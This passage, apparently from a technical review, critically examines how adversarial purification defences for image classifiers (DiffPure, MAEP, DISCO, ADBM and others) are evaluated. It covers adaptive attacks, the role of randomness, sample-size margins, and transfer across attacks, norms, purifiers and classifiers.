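With 100 denoising steps, their test needs 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 evaluations of the diffusion network per image, or about 205 million for 512 images. With five steps, it needs only 20,000 per image, which they describe as comparable to the computation AutoAttack requires.

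### AutoAttack and random purifiers

AutoAttack is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, but it can be a weaker test of a purifier than PGD with EOT. In Lee and Kim's experiments at ℓ∞ 8/255, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. ADP, an earlier related purifier by Yoon and colleagues, kept 59.53% and 33.48%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the gaps were much smaller, about two points for DiffPure and six for ADP.

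One likely reason is that AutoAttack's versions of PGD set their step size by checking whether the loss has improved. A random purifier makes the loss vary from run to run even when the image stays the same, so the check is unreliable.

In Dou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests at ℓ∞ 8/255, the accuracy of the fine-tuned MaskDiT version of AMRM-Pure varied with the attack. It was 85.41% under BPDA, 75.83% under AutoAttack and 62.13% under PGD with EOT.

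AutoAttack with EOT is sometimes stronger than PGD with EOT, though. In Dou and colleagues' ℓ2 tests with a budget of 1 and a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, it lowered the accuracy of the two masked-autoencoder versions by 0.75 and 1.61 points more than PGD did. A tester can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives both.

### How much of the robustness is randomness?

Even a long attack with EOT may not show what a randomized purifier contributes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) separates a diffusion purifier's measured robustness into the part that remains when the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers and the part that comes from the attacker's difficulty in finding a good direction without knowing them.

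When the purifier was run repeatedly on the same image with different random numbers, the changes it made had an average correlation of only 0.22. When the random numbers were fixed and the image was varied slightly, the correlation was 0.93. The purifier's own randomness was estimated to affect the output about 170 times as much as an attack-sized change to the input.

EOT averages out the error in the gradient, but it still produces a single compromise direction. If the most damaging perturbation differs from one random run to the next, that direction can't match it every time.

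Fixing the random numbers removes this obstacle. Liu, Liu and colleagues, who designed ADDT, tested DiffPure this way and found 16.8% robust accuracy, as cited by Liu and Wei. The gap between this result and the 45.83% measured by Li and colleagues suggests that well over half of DiffPure's remaining robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random numbers, although the two tests may differ in other settings.

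That dependence need not make the protection worthless. If an operator draws fresh random numbers for each image, an attacker can't know them in advance, and for someone with a single attempt the higher figure is the relevant one. But many attackers can try again. Suppose an adversarial example has a 10% chance of fooling the pipeline on each random run. Over ten independent tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

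1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so an image that counts as 90% safe on a single run is only 35% safe against ten submissions.

When a purifier is randomised, robust accuracy averaged over single runs doesn't show how often an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean that half the images are always classified correctly and the other half never are, in which case accuracy would still be 50% after ten tries. It could also mean that every image has a 50% chance of being classified correctly on each try, in which case only about 0.1% would be classified correctly all ten times. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to submit each adversarial example several times and report how many are classified correctly every time.

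### The same purifiers under two kinds of attacker

Four older purifiers have both non-adaptive scores from Chen and Lu and adaptive scores from Dou and colleagues. The table also includes Lee and Kim's 0.00% for DISCO and a second figure for ScoreOpt from Li and colleagues.

| Purifier | Non-adaptive or originally published score (%) | Adaptive score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 87.29 (AutoAttack) | 42.20 |
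| ScoreOpt | 89.01 (AutoAttack) | 22.07 as labelled by Dou and colleagues; 13.28 in Li and colleagues |
| SOAP | 63.10 (PGD) | 4.56 |
| ADP (Yoon and colleagues) | 85.45 (PGD) | 37.65 |
| DISCO | 85.33 (AutoAttack) | 0.00 |
| MAEP | 88.73 (AutoAttack) | Not reported |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.*

The columns differ in test setup as well as in the attacker's knowledge. Chen and Lu used a WideResNet-28-10 for their own tests but copied the SOAP and ADP scores from the original papers. The adaptive scores for DiffPure, ScoreOpt and ADP come from a larger WideResNet-70-16. SOAP's adaptive score comes from a WideResNet-28-10, but SOAP's clean accuracy is 96.93% in one source and 91.89% in the other, so the setups were not identical.

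The classifier is unlikely to explain gaps of 45 points or more. Dou and colleagues tested four versions of their own purifier with both classifiers, and robust accuracy was only 1.5 to 2.8 points higher with the larger one. Most of the low scores were also obtained with the larger classifier, which should have raised them slightly.

The 22.07% listed for ScoreOpt is probably GDMP's score, mislabelled. Dou and colleagues attribute it to the ScoreOpt paper, but Li and colleagues had already published the same clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores for GDMP and gave ScoreOpt 13.28%. Lee and Kim separately reported 24.06% for GDMP, which is close to 22.07%. The other older scores in Dou and colleagues' table also match Li and colleagues' figures, so they appear to be copied rather than measured independently. SOAP's score has some independent support, because SOAP is the defence by Shi and colleagues that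 scored 3.7% in the 2022 re-test.

Non-adaptive scores are also a poor way to rank purifiers. ScoreOpt scores higher than DiffPure and ADP under non-adaptive attacks (left-hand column) but lower than both under adaptive attacks (right-hand column), on either reading of its score. MAEP's high non-adaptive score is therefore weak evidence of where it would rank under an adaptive attack.

### Similarity to the clean image

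Some researchers also judge purifiers by how closely their output resembles the original image, but this doesn't measure robustness. On ImageNet, Chen and Lu report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means a closer match) of 34.80 decibels for MAEP and 25.50 for DiffPure, which is reasonable evidence that MAEP damages images less. In the same comparison, DDA, a diffusion model designed to repair ordinary image corruptions, scores 25.51 decibels, almost the same as DiffPure. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, however, DDA keeps only 1.37% accuracy, while Chen and Lu quote 67.11% for DiffPure.

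Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers usually move an attacked image further from the clean one. With the original sampler on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. Any protection the purifier gives therefore doesn't come from restoring the original pixels.

### When robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy

A published table can show that an attack was weak if it reports robust accuracy above clean accuracy. The perturbation budget allows a change of zero, so the attacker can submit any clean image that the pipeline already mislabels. An attacker who makes the best choice for every image therefore can't leave robust accuracy above clean accuracy.

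MAEP's results on CIFAR-100 break this rule, with an accuracy of 73.67% on clean images and 76.22% under AutoAttack. If both figures cover the same images, the pipeline mislabelled at least 2.55% of them when they were clean but labelled those correctly after the attack. The gap is larger for DISCO, with 69.78% on clean images and 76.91% under AutoAttack.

Chen and Lu suggest this may be because both purifiers learn from attacked images. But robustness depends on the worst image an attacker could choose, not on one fixed set of perturbed images. MAEP's robust accuracy can't exceed 73.67%, its accuracy when the attacker leaves every image alone. Under PGD, which is supposed to be weaker than AutoAttack, its accuracy was 70.96%, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than that.

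This check can reveal that an attack is weak, but it can't show that an attack is strong. MAEP passes it on CIFAR-10, even though that attack also didn't take the purifier into account. Small violations can also be due to chance if the purifier is random. In Dou and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored 89.15% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 90.51% under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. The tests used about 500 images, too few for a difference of this size to mean much.

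### What 512 images can show

Because adaptive attacks are expensive, Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images, and later papers kept this number. If the true robust accuracy is 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of images is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 512) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 percentage points either way. Lee and Kim's 46.84% for DiffPure and Li and colleagues' 45.83% are therefore indistinguishable.

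Repeating the attack on the same images doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of images. Lee and Kim report an uncertainty of 1.44 points for DiffPure, the standard deviation over five runs on a fixed set of 512 images. That figure reflects the randomness of the purifier and the attack but not the choice of images.

A small difference between two purifiers' scores can be due to the choice of test images. Li and colleagues report 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure at ℓ∞ 8/255, a gap of 5.5 points. If the two scores came from separate random sets of 512 images, the margin of error on their difference would be about 6.1 points, more than the gap itself. Testing both purifiers on the same images would usually give a smaller margin, but calculating it requires the result for each image. ADBM also leads by 5.3 points at ℓ1 12 and 2.5 points at ℓ2 1, which makes a real advantage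 more likely.

### The defenders' reply

Li and colleagues consider attacks by someone who doesn't know the purifier "more realistic", though their own adaptive test is among the strictest. Many outsiders can only submit images and see the answers, or compute an attack on a substitute network.

Purifiers do very well under such attacks. Li and colleagues tested ADBM and DiffPure on SVHN at ℓ∞ 8/255 with three attacks that query the pipeline and one computed on the undefended classifier. ADBM's accuracy averaged 93.21% over the four attacks and DiffPure's averaged 92.20%, both close to their clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison averaged 81.38%.

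When the attacker has full knowledge, the order reverses. Dou and colleagues list 47.90% for ADBM, 39.70% for DiffPure and 61.85% for a network from the same adversarial-training paper, also on SVHN at ℓ∞ 8/255. An operator choosing between the two kinds of defence would need to decide which attacker to plan for.

The high scores against outsiders may still overstate a purifier's robustness. Query-based attacks compare the pipeline's outputs for slightly different images, and a randomized purifier makes those outputs inconsistent. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the outputs might do better, but would need more queries.

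Wang and colleagues argue that an operator can't count on keeping the purifier secret either. Li and colleagues, for example, ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model published by other researchers, which an attacker could also download.

### A minimum protocol for testing transfer

A transfer test has to compare protection before and after a change of attack, classifier or image collection, and the errors described above can affect either measurement. For example, suppose a purifier scores 88% with one classifier and 87% with another under non-adaptive attacks. Its protection against uninformed attackers may have transferred, but both pipelines could still score 0% under an exact-gradient attack. A credible test would need at least the following.

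1. The tester states the attack, budget, classifier and attacker's knowledge for every score, along with the attack, classifier and images used to train the purifier. Without the training details, nobody can tell whether a test condition is new.

2. Only one condition changes at a time. If a new image collection requires a new classifier, the tester also trains a purifier on the new collection and tests it with the same classifier and budget. The gap between the two purifiers then shows what the change of images cost.

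3. The designer fixes the purifier's settings before the test. Li and colleagues raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% by increasing the noise from 100 to 150 steps, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. Choosing the noise level separately for each condition could hide a failure to transfer.

4. The tester computes a new adaptive attack for each pipeline, with gradients through the whole purifier. Examples saved from the old pipeline would measure attack transfer instead. Li and colleagues' 200 steps and 20 EOT runs are a reasonable starting point, provided that doubling either one doesn't lower the score.

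5. The tester adds AutoAttack, a query-based attack and a non-adaptive attack, and counts an image as robust only if the pipeline labels it correctly under all of them and without any attack. This guarantees that robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The non-adaptive score should also appear separately, for readers concerned with uninformed attackers.

6. For a random purifier, the tester reports accuracy on a single run, the share of images that survive ten submissions, and accuracy when the attacker knows the random numbers.

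7. Both conditions use the same images where possible, and enough of them for the size of the effect. With 2,000 images the margin at 50% accuracy is about 2.2 points, and with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images it is about 1 point. The tester publishes the result for each image, so that others can calculate the margin on the difference.

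## Does a purifier built against one attack stop others?

A convincing test of transfer between attacks would take a purifier trained against a known attack, change only the attack, and give the attacker full knowledge of the purifier and classifier. Very few published tests meet all three conditions. The highest scores come from the easiest tests, where the new attack closely resembles the one used in training and the attacker doesn't account for the purifier.

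### A new algorithm with the same budget

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, Chen and Lu report that MAEP has a robust accuracy of 86.19% under non-adaptive PGD and 88.73% under non-adaptive AutoAttack. They present results like these as evidence that the defence generalizes across attacks.

AutoAttack starts with an improved version of PGD, then runs three other attacks, including the gradient-free Square Attack, only on images that the classifier still labels correctly. In a non-adaptive test, the attack runs against the classifier without the purifier, and ordinary PGD already reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0%. The improved version very probably does the same. If so, the other three attacks ran on almost no images, and the test compared two versions of PGD.

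MAEP's training attack is also unknown, and may have been either PGD or AutoAttack. DISCO's results are easier to interpret because Ho and Vasconcelos trained it on PGD at 8/255. The table also includes DiffPure, which was not trained on any attack and so can serve as a control.

| Purifier | Training attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
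| MAEP | Not stated | 86.19 | 88.73 | 70.96 | 76.22 |
| DISCO | PGD | 82.99 | 85.33 | 73.36 | 76.91 |
| DiffPure | None | 87.12 | 87.29 | 59.27 | 61.19 |

*Robust accuracy (%) under non-adaptive attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10, from Chen and Lu.*

DISCO was trained on PGD but does slightly better against AutoAttack, so it shows no sign of having specialised in PGD. All three purifiers score higher against AutoAttack, even though it is supposed to be the stronger attack. Its strength was measured against classifiers, and when neither attack accounts for the purifier, the attack that fools the classifier more thoroughly doesn't necessarily survive purification better.

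Chen and Lu say that DISCO also resists FAB, BPDA, FGSM and BIM. Success against FGSM and BIM adds little evidence of transfer, because both are simpler relatives of PGD. FGSM takes a single gradient step and BIM takes several. BPDA is a stronger test, but DISCO did much worse under it in Lee and Kim's comparison. When an adaptive version of DISCO's own training attack uses exact gradients, DISCO's accuracy falls to zero at the budget it was trained for, so it has little protection to transfer to other attacks.

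Attack generalization may also seem common because the standard for it is low. In a table comparing nine defences, Chen and Lu credit eight with it, including TRADES, an adversarial-training method. Nie and colleagues, however, say that most adversarial-training methods resist only the attack they were trained with. These statements can both be true if Chen and Lu mean related attack algorithms within one perturbation budget, and Nie and colleagues mean different kinds of perturbation.

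Among the attacks left out of IMPure's training, improved versions of PGD reduced accuracy less than attacks designed to transfer between classifiers did. This would be expected if protection weakens when a new attack is less like those used in training.

Attacks that use no gradients differ even more from the attack a purifier was built against. Dou and colleagues tested AMRM-Pure and RAMRM-Pure, the variant fine-tuned on ℓ∞ attacks, against Square Attack, RayS and FAB (which does use gradients). The attacker had no knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fine-tuning raised the masked-autoencoder version's accuracy from 78.59% to 90.25% under Square Attack and from 77.29% to 92.31% under RayS. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so most of the gain came from better resistance to the attacks.

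This is a sign of transfer, though against weak attacks. Square Attack left even the undefended classifier with 19.15% accuracy, and the pipeline's accuracy under RayS (92.31%) was higher than its clean accuracy (90.09%). On SVHN, the same fine-tuning changed the scores by less than 0.2 points, because the purifier already scored within two points of its clean accuracy.

### A new norm, and whether the attack is simply weaker

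MAEP scores 91.04% under non-adaptive AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5 and 88.73% at ℓ∞ 8/255. It was probably trained on ℓ∞ attacks, which would mean it does better against a type of perturbation it wasn't trained on. The simplest explanation is that the ℓ2 attack is weaker.

A rough calculation shows how much less. Suppose that k of an image's colour values affect the classifier's loss, each with the same gradient size m, and that the loss is roughly linear for small changes. An ℓ∞ attacker can move all k values by 8/255 and raise the loss by

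(8/255) · k · m

An ℓ2 attacker does best by spreading the length of 0.5 evenly over the same k values, which gives each a change of 0.5/√k and raises the loss by

0.5 · √k · m

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks raise the loss equally when k is about 254, or 8% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The ℓ2 attack is stronger only if the classifier's sensitivity is concentrated in fewer values than that. If all 3,072 values matter equally, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about 96m and the ℓ2 attack by about 28m.

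Purifiers that were not trained on any attack can be used to check whether the ℓ2 budget makes the attack weaker. If it does, they should also lose less accuracy under that budget.

| Purifier | Trained on attacks? | Points lost at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Points lost at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | Yes | 3.57 | 1.09 |
| DISCO | Yes | 3.93 | 0.73 |
| ScoreOpt-N | No | 9.52 | 0.87 |
| ScoreOpt-O | No | 0.17 | 0.42 |

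*Clean accuracy minus accuracy under non-adaptive AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, calculated from Chen and Lu's results. ScoreOpt-N and ScoreOpt-O are two forms of the same diffusion-based method.*

ScoreOpt-N, which was not trained for any particular norm, improves the most. ScoreOpt-O's score barely drops under either attack, and its 92.19% at ℓ2 0.5 is the highest in the comparison. MAEP's result fits the general pattern and is not separate evidence that its training carried over to a new norm.

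Chen and Lu's image-quality figures suggest that purification did not carry over from the ℓ∞ attack to the ℓ2 attack at the level of pixels. After DISCO purifies images attacked at ℓ∞ 8/255, their peak signal-to-noise ratio is 36.26 decibels. For images attacked at ℓ2 0.5, it is 34.48 decibels, which means a larger error. These ratios correspond to ℓ2 errors of about 0.85 and 1.05. The ℓ∞ attack can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so DISCO may have removed half of it or more. The ℓ2 attack has a length of at most 0.5, so the purified images are about twice as far from the originals as the attacked ones were. MAEP's figures are similar.

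According to the appendix heading, these figures compare purified images with the originals, but according to the text, they compare purified images with attacked ones. On either reading, purification brought the ℓ2-attacked images no closer to the originals. On the second, DISCO moved them by 1.05, which would leave them at least 0.55 from the originals.

Yet the classifier labels 88.53% of those images correctly, almost as many as without an attack. Perturbations computed against a bare classifier are evidently fragile, and a purifier can defeat them by disturbing them, without restoring the original image. Even a blur can do this. When Wang and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of its 5 × 5 neighbourhood, the success rate of ordinary PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet-type images fell from 100% to 31.4%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 19.4%. A blur learns nothing from any attack,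 so a purifier can get high scores of this kind without having learned anything that transfers.

### Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks and testing on others

Adaptive tests of purifiers trained with and without attacks are more informative. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned RAMRM-Pure on ℓ∞ attacks and tested it under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, using PGD on the whole pipeline. The difference between its scores and those of the untuned AMRM-Pure shows how much fine-tuning helped against each norm.

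| Images and version | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain under ℓ∞ (seen) | Gain under ℓ2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 1.52 | 4.62 | 7.22 |
| CIFAR-10, MaskDiT | 1.08 | 11.56 | 9.04 |
| CIFAR-100, MAE | 0.94 | 5.25 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100, MaskDiT | −0.16 | 5.52 | 6.76 |
| SVHN, MAE | −0.07 | 11.56 | 5.22 |
| SVHN, MaskDiT | 0.48 | 9.33 | 3.80 |
| ImageNet, MAE | 11.32 | 4.73 | 6.30 |
| ImageNet, MaskDiT | 4.00 | 4.58 | 5.60 |

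*Percentage points gained through fine-tuning, calculated from Dou and colleagues' results. Budgets are ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 1, or 4/255 and 0.5 for ImageNet. The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, or a ResNet-101 for ImageNet.*

The average gain is 7.1 points against the norm used in fine-tuning and 5.8 points against the other norm. Each score comes from only 512 images, but all eight ℓ2 gains are positive, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. These results are the best evidence that training a purifier on one norm helps it against another.

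The masked autoencoder's ImageNet result is an exception. Before fine-tuning, the pipeline labelled 67.53% of clean images correctly and 35.95% under the ℓ2 attack, so it kept about 53% of its clean accuracy. After fine-tuning, the figures were 78.85% and 42.25%, so it kept about 54%. The proportion barely changed for the ℓ∞ attack either. Fine-tuning raised every score because the purifier did less damage to ordinary images, but it hardly improved resistance to either attack.

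The perturbations allowed under the two norms also overlap. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 4.6 steps out of 255. This is well within the 8 steps allowed in the ℓ∞ attacks, so the purifier may have been trained on many similar perturbations. An ℓ2 attack goes beyond the ℓ∞ limit only if it is concentrated enough to change some values by more than 8 steps.

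The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, is a harder test. Dou and colleagues limited this sum to 12, enough to push 12 values from one end of their range to the other. Spread evenly, the same total would move each value by a single step, so an attacker gains more by concentrating the change on the most sensitive values.

The fine-tuned masked autoencoder loses its lead over DiffPure under the ℓ1 attack. On CIFAR-100, it scores 19.53% against DiffPure's 11.57% under the ℓ∞ attack, but 12.97% against 13.51% under the ℓ1 attack. On CIFAR-10, it leads by 2 to 6 points under the ℓ∞ attack, depending on the classifier, but by only 0.1 points under the ℓ1 attack. The extra protection therefore seems largely specific to the norm used in fine-tuning, or to norms close to it.

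The MaskDiT version does much better against ℓ1 attacks, scoring 65.11% on CIFAR-10, 41.15% on CIFAR-100 and 55.53% on SVHN. Dou and colleagues don't report ℓ1 scores for MaskDiT without fine-tuning, so the improvement could come from the fine-tuning or from a better generative model.

ADBM allows a cleaner comparison because it is a diffusion purifier much like DiffPure, with added training on ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, its lead over DiffPure was largest at ℓ∞ and smallest at ℓ2. In the SVHN scores listed by Dou and colleagues, it led by 8.2 points at ℓ∞, 5.1 at ℓ1 and 2.4 at ℓ2. On both datasets, ADBM gained most against the norm it was trained on and kept part of that gain against the others. Dou and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues' work on AToP as showing that fine-tuning with a classification loss improves robustness to both seen and unseen attacks, which is why they adopted it.

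A purifier's scores can differ between attacks only because some attacks are weaker, and this can look like a transfer effect. Dou and colleagues ran four attack algorithms at an ℓ2 budget of 1, with exact gradients and EOT. The fine-tuned MaskDiT version scored 86.11% under DeepFool, 80.58% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 73.59% under AutoAttack and 69.57% under PGD. DiffPure had no attack training, yet its scores follow the same order, from 78.40% under DeepFool to 60.80% under PGD, so MaskDiT scored higher under DeepFool than under PGD because DeepFool is the weaker attack, not because of its training.

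The evidence is also noisy. The 69.57% score under PGD should match the 75.50% ℓ2 score that the same paper reports elsewhere for this purifier and classifier. The 6-point gap is as large as most of the ℓ2 gains in the table.

### Does training only on clean images solve the problem?

Nie and colleagues expect DiffPure to stop unseen attacks because its diffusion model was trained only on clean images and so could not overfit to a particular attack. Their theorem about added noise is not specific to any attack either.

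DiffPure's reported robust accuracy against unseen threats was up to 36 points higher than that of the latest adversarial-training methods. The threats included spatial distortion, which shifts parts of an image instead of recolouring them. A norm on pixel values is a poor measure of such changes. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the values along it change by the full 255 levels, though a person would hardly notice.

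DiffPure's 36-point lead over adversarially trained networks is the largest among several comparisons, and its early adaptive scores were too high. Its accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 fell by about 25 points when better attacks replaced the adjoint method. The adversarially trained networks have no purifier, so the weaker attacks didn't inflate their scores in the same way. A drop of that size would cut the 36-point lead to about 11 points and could erase the smaller leads.

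In more recent adaptive tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 42.20% at ℓ∞ 8/255, 44.30% at ℓ1 12 and 60.80% at ℓ2 1, compared with a clean accuracy of 92.50%. Its accuracy doesn't collapse when the norm changes, which supports the claim that training on clean images avoids a bias towards one attack. But accuracy still drops by about 50 points at ℓ∞, 48 at ℓ1 and 32 at ℓ2, so training on clean images doesn't guarantee strong protection.

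Choosing a noise level also means assuming how large the perturbation will be. Nie and colleagues explain that the best amount of noise is usually small because adversarial perturbations are usually small. A visible patch can change pixels far more. Covering a 5 × 5 area of a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 colour values by their full range, with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.7. Noise that hides a change of 8 steps would leave such a patch visible, and the diffusion model might restore it as part of the scene.

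A backdoor trigger raises the same difficulty. The attacker tampers with the classifier's training so that a particular pattern in an image produces a label the attacker chose. A masked autoencoder may have an advantage here, because it can hide the patches containing the pattern and rebuild them from their surroundings. MAEP loses this advantage because it takes in the whole image when purifying. Its scores under faint perturbations don't show how well it handles adversarial patches or backdoor triggers.

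### An attack computed on another purifier

All the adaptive attacks so far required access to the target purifier. Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could instead compute the perturbation on a different purifier. They used a fast DDIM-based diffusion purifier as the surrogate, ran PGD with EOT through it and the classifier, and fed the resulting images unchanged to eight other purifiers.

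The targets were a mean filter, a Gaussian filter with added noise, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers. Each processed the input to the same normally trained ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget was ℓ∞ 4/255. Each test used 500 ImageNet-type images from a 2017 competition on adversarial defence.

| Target | Wrong with no attack | PGD on the classifier alone | Mean filter as surrogate | DDIM as surrogate |
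|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0.0 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

*Share of images mislabelled (%), from Wang and colleagues. The "no attack" column is 100 minus their clean accuracy.*

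With DDIM as the surrogate, the attack's average success rate is 79.5% across the eight purifiers, or 80.4% if the classifier without a purifier is included. Ordinary PGD raises DiffPure's error rate only from 4.8% to 6.0%, but the attack computed on DDIM raises it to 63.6%. The same attack gives SSNI, which adjusts the noise to each image, an error rate of 91.2%. The classifier without a purifier has an error rate of 87.6%, so it does better against this attack without SSNI.

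The transferred attack seems to work about as well against DiffPure as a direct one. After the transferred attack, DiffPure's pipeline still correctly labelled about 38% of the images it had labelled correctly before. In Dou and colleagues' ImageNet test, where the attacker had the same budget and full access to DiffPure, accuracy fell from 77.51% to 30.15%, about 39% of its original level. The classifiers, images and attack settings differ, and the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that keeping a diffusion purifier's details secret protects it very little.

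Part of the success may have come from damage to the image that would confuse any system. To check this, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attack could make the target give one particular wrong label, which random damage would rarely do. At a larger budget of 16/255, it succeeded in 66.0% of cases against DiffPure and in 82.3% on average. The perturbations evidently pushed different pipelines towards the same wrong answer.

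Attacks transfer poorly in the other direction. An attack computed on the mean filter always succeeds against both that filter and the Gaussian one, but it succeeds only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. Breaking one purifier therefore doesn't necessarily break the others, and a diffusion purifier is a much better starting point for an attacker than a blur.

These results suggest that switching at random between similar purifiers would do little to stop attackers. If an operator chose at random among DiffPure, ContrastDiff and DCDefense for each image, the attack computed on DDIM would still succeed about 64% of the time.

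### How much of this is shared by design

The surrogate and the targets have a lot in common, which limits how far the results apply. Most obviously, they share a classifier, to which the attacker has full access. Wang and colleagues point out that a shared classifier isn't enough to explain the transfer, because attacks computed on the filters use the same classifier and fail against most diffusion purifiers. But this doesn't show that the attacks would still transfer if the classifier changed.

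The diffusion purifiers may also be similar in their details. Chen and Lu note that most of them modify DiffPure's backward run and reuse the same pre-trained model. Wang and colleagues also set the surrogate to 150 noise steps, the same as four of the five diffusion targets. DDIM with these settings is close to a faster DiffPure, so an attack that transfers from one to the other is weak evidence of transfer between different designs. The results for JPEG, at 82.2%, and MimicDiffusion, which uses 1,000 noise steps, are better evidence.

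Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system labelled correctly before the attack, but the purifiers' clean accuracy in their results ranges from 87.0% to 97.8%. They may have selected images using only the bare classifier, which does score 100%. If so, some of the attack successes they counted would be errors that the purifier itself causes. These errors could account for at most 13 percentage points of the attack success rate for the mean filter and 4.8 for DiffPure, so the main finding stands.

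### What the sensitivity maps measure

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared weak spots, which they locate with adversarial sensitivity maps. These maps show where small changes to an image still have an effect after purification. Computing them does not require gradients, so the method works for JPEG compression and for purifiers with random outputs.

To make a map, they purify an image ten times and average the results. They then add random noise that moves every colour value up or down by 16 steps out of 255, purify the noisy image ten times, and record how the average output has changed. They repeat this for five noise patterns and give each colour value one of three labels:

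- 0, or "purified", if the output never changed by more than 2 steps;
- −1, or "smooth", if it changed by more than 2 steps all five times and always in the same direction, although the noise at that position went both up and down;
- +1, or "sensitive", in every other case.

For example, output changes of +1, −1, 0, +2 and −1 steps get the label 0. Changes of +5, +4, +6, +5 and +3 get the label −1 if the noise had both signs, because the purifier pushed the value the same way regardless of the input. Changes of +9, −7, +8, −10 and +6 get the label +1, because the noise passed through.

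The similarity between two purifiers is the cosine similarity of their maps, averaged over 100 images, where 1 means identical maps and 0 means no overall agreement. Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity. The maps also suggest why the direction of transfer matters. A filter leaves many positions sensitive, so an attack computed on it may rely on positions that a diffusion purifier cleans. A diffusion purifier leaves fewer sensitive positions, and an attack confined to those is more likely to also get through a filter.

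The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can be high by chance. Suppose two purifiers each leave 80% of positions sensitive and clean the other 20%, independently of each other. Both maps would have +1 at 64% of positions, and the cosine similarity would be 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. A positive score may therefore show only that both purifiers leave many positions sensitive. Comparing each map with a shuffled version of the other would show how much of the agreement is due to chance, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

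The maps also omit the classifier and use random noise four times as large as the attack. They can show where a perturbation might survive, but not whether it would change the label. The success rates are stronger evidence of shared vulnerability, and the maps offer one plausible explanation for it.

None of the eight targets is a masked autoencoder or was trained on attacked images, so MAEP could respond differently. But it changes images only slightly, as the filters and JPEG do, and those were among the easiest targets for the attack computed on DDIM. MAEP would probably do badly too, unless it learned in training to remove this new kind of perturbation. Testing this would be quick, since Wang and colleagues computed each attacked image in 2.3 minutes.

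## Does a purifier built with one classifier protect another?

All the purifiers in Wang and colleagues' transfer tests were placed in front of the same ResNet-50, so those tests can't show what happens when the classifier changes. Suppose a developer has built a purifier P with the help of classifier A, and an operator wants to use it to protect classifier B. Researchers have tested this in three ways that are easy to confuse:

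1. Compute attack images on A alone, purify them, and give them to B.
2. Compute new attack images on B alone, purify them, and give them to B.
3. Compute new attack images on P and B together, and give them to that pipeline.

In all three experiments, the score is the share of images for which B(P(x′)) is the correct label. The attacker maximises the loss L(A(x′), y) in the first experiment, L(B(x′), y) in the second and L(B(P(x′)), y) in the third.

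In the first experiment, the attacker has access to neither B nor the purifier. In the second, the attacker has B but doesn't know that a purifier protects it. Only the third tests protection against an informed attacker.

### Images that B would have classified correctly anyway

The first experiment is hard to interpret because B may resist the attack even without the purifier. Wang and colleagues ran PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255 on a normally trained ResNet-50, using 500 images that all the classifiers in the comparison labelled correctly before the attack. The ResNet-50 mislabelled all 500 attacked images. They then gave the same attacked images to three other undefended classifiers. ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, mislabelled 3.4% of them, and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-B mislabelled 1.4% and 3.6%.

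The average is 2.8%, so a purifier that returned every image unchanged would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 97%. The percentages correspond to 17, 7 and 18 images out of 500, and a purifier could improve the result only on these images. If it restored the correct label for half of them, average robust accuracy would rise from 97.2% to 98.6%. A purifier that moderately damaged ordinary images would score lower than using no purifier, however well it removed perturbations.

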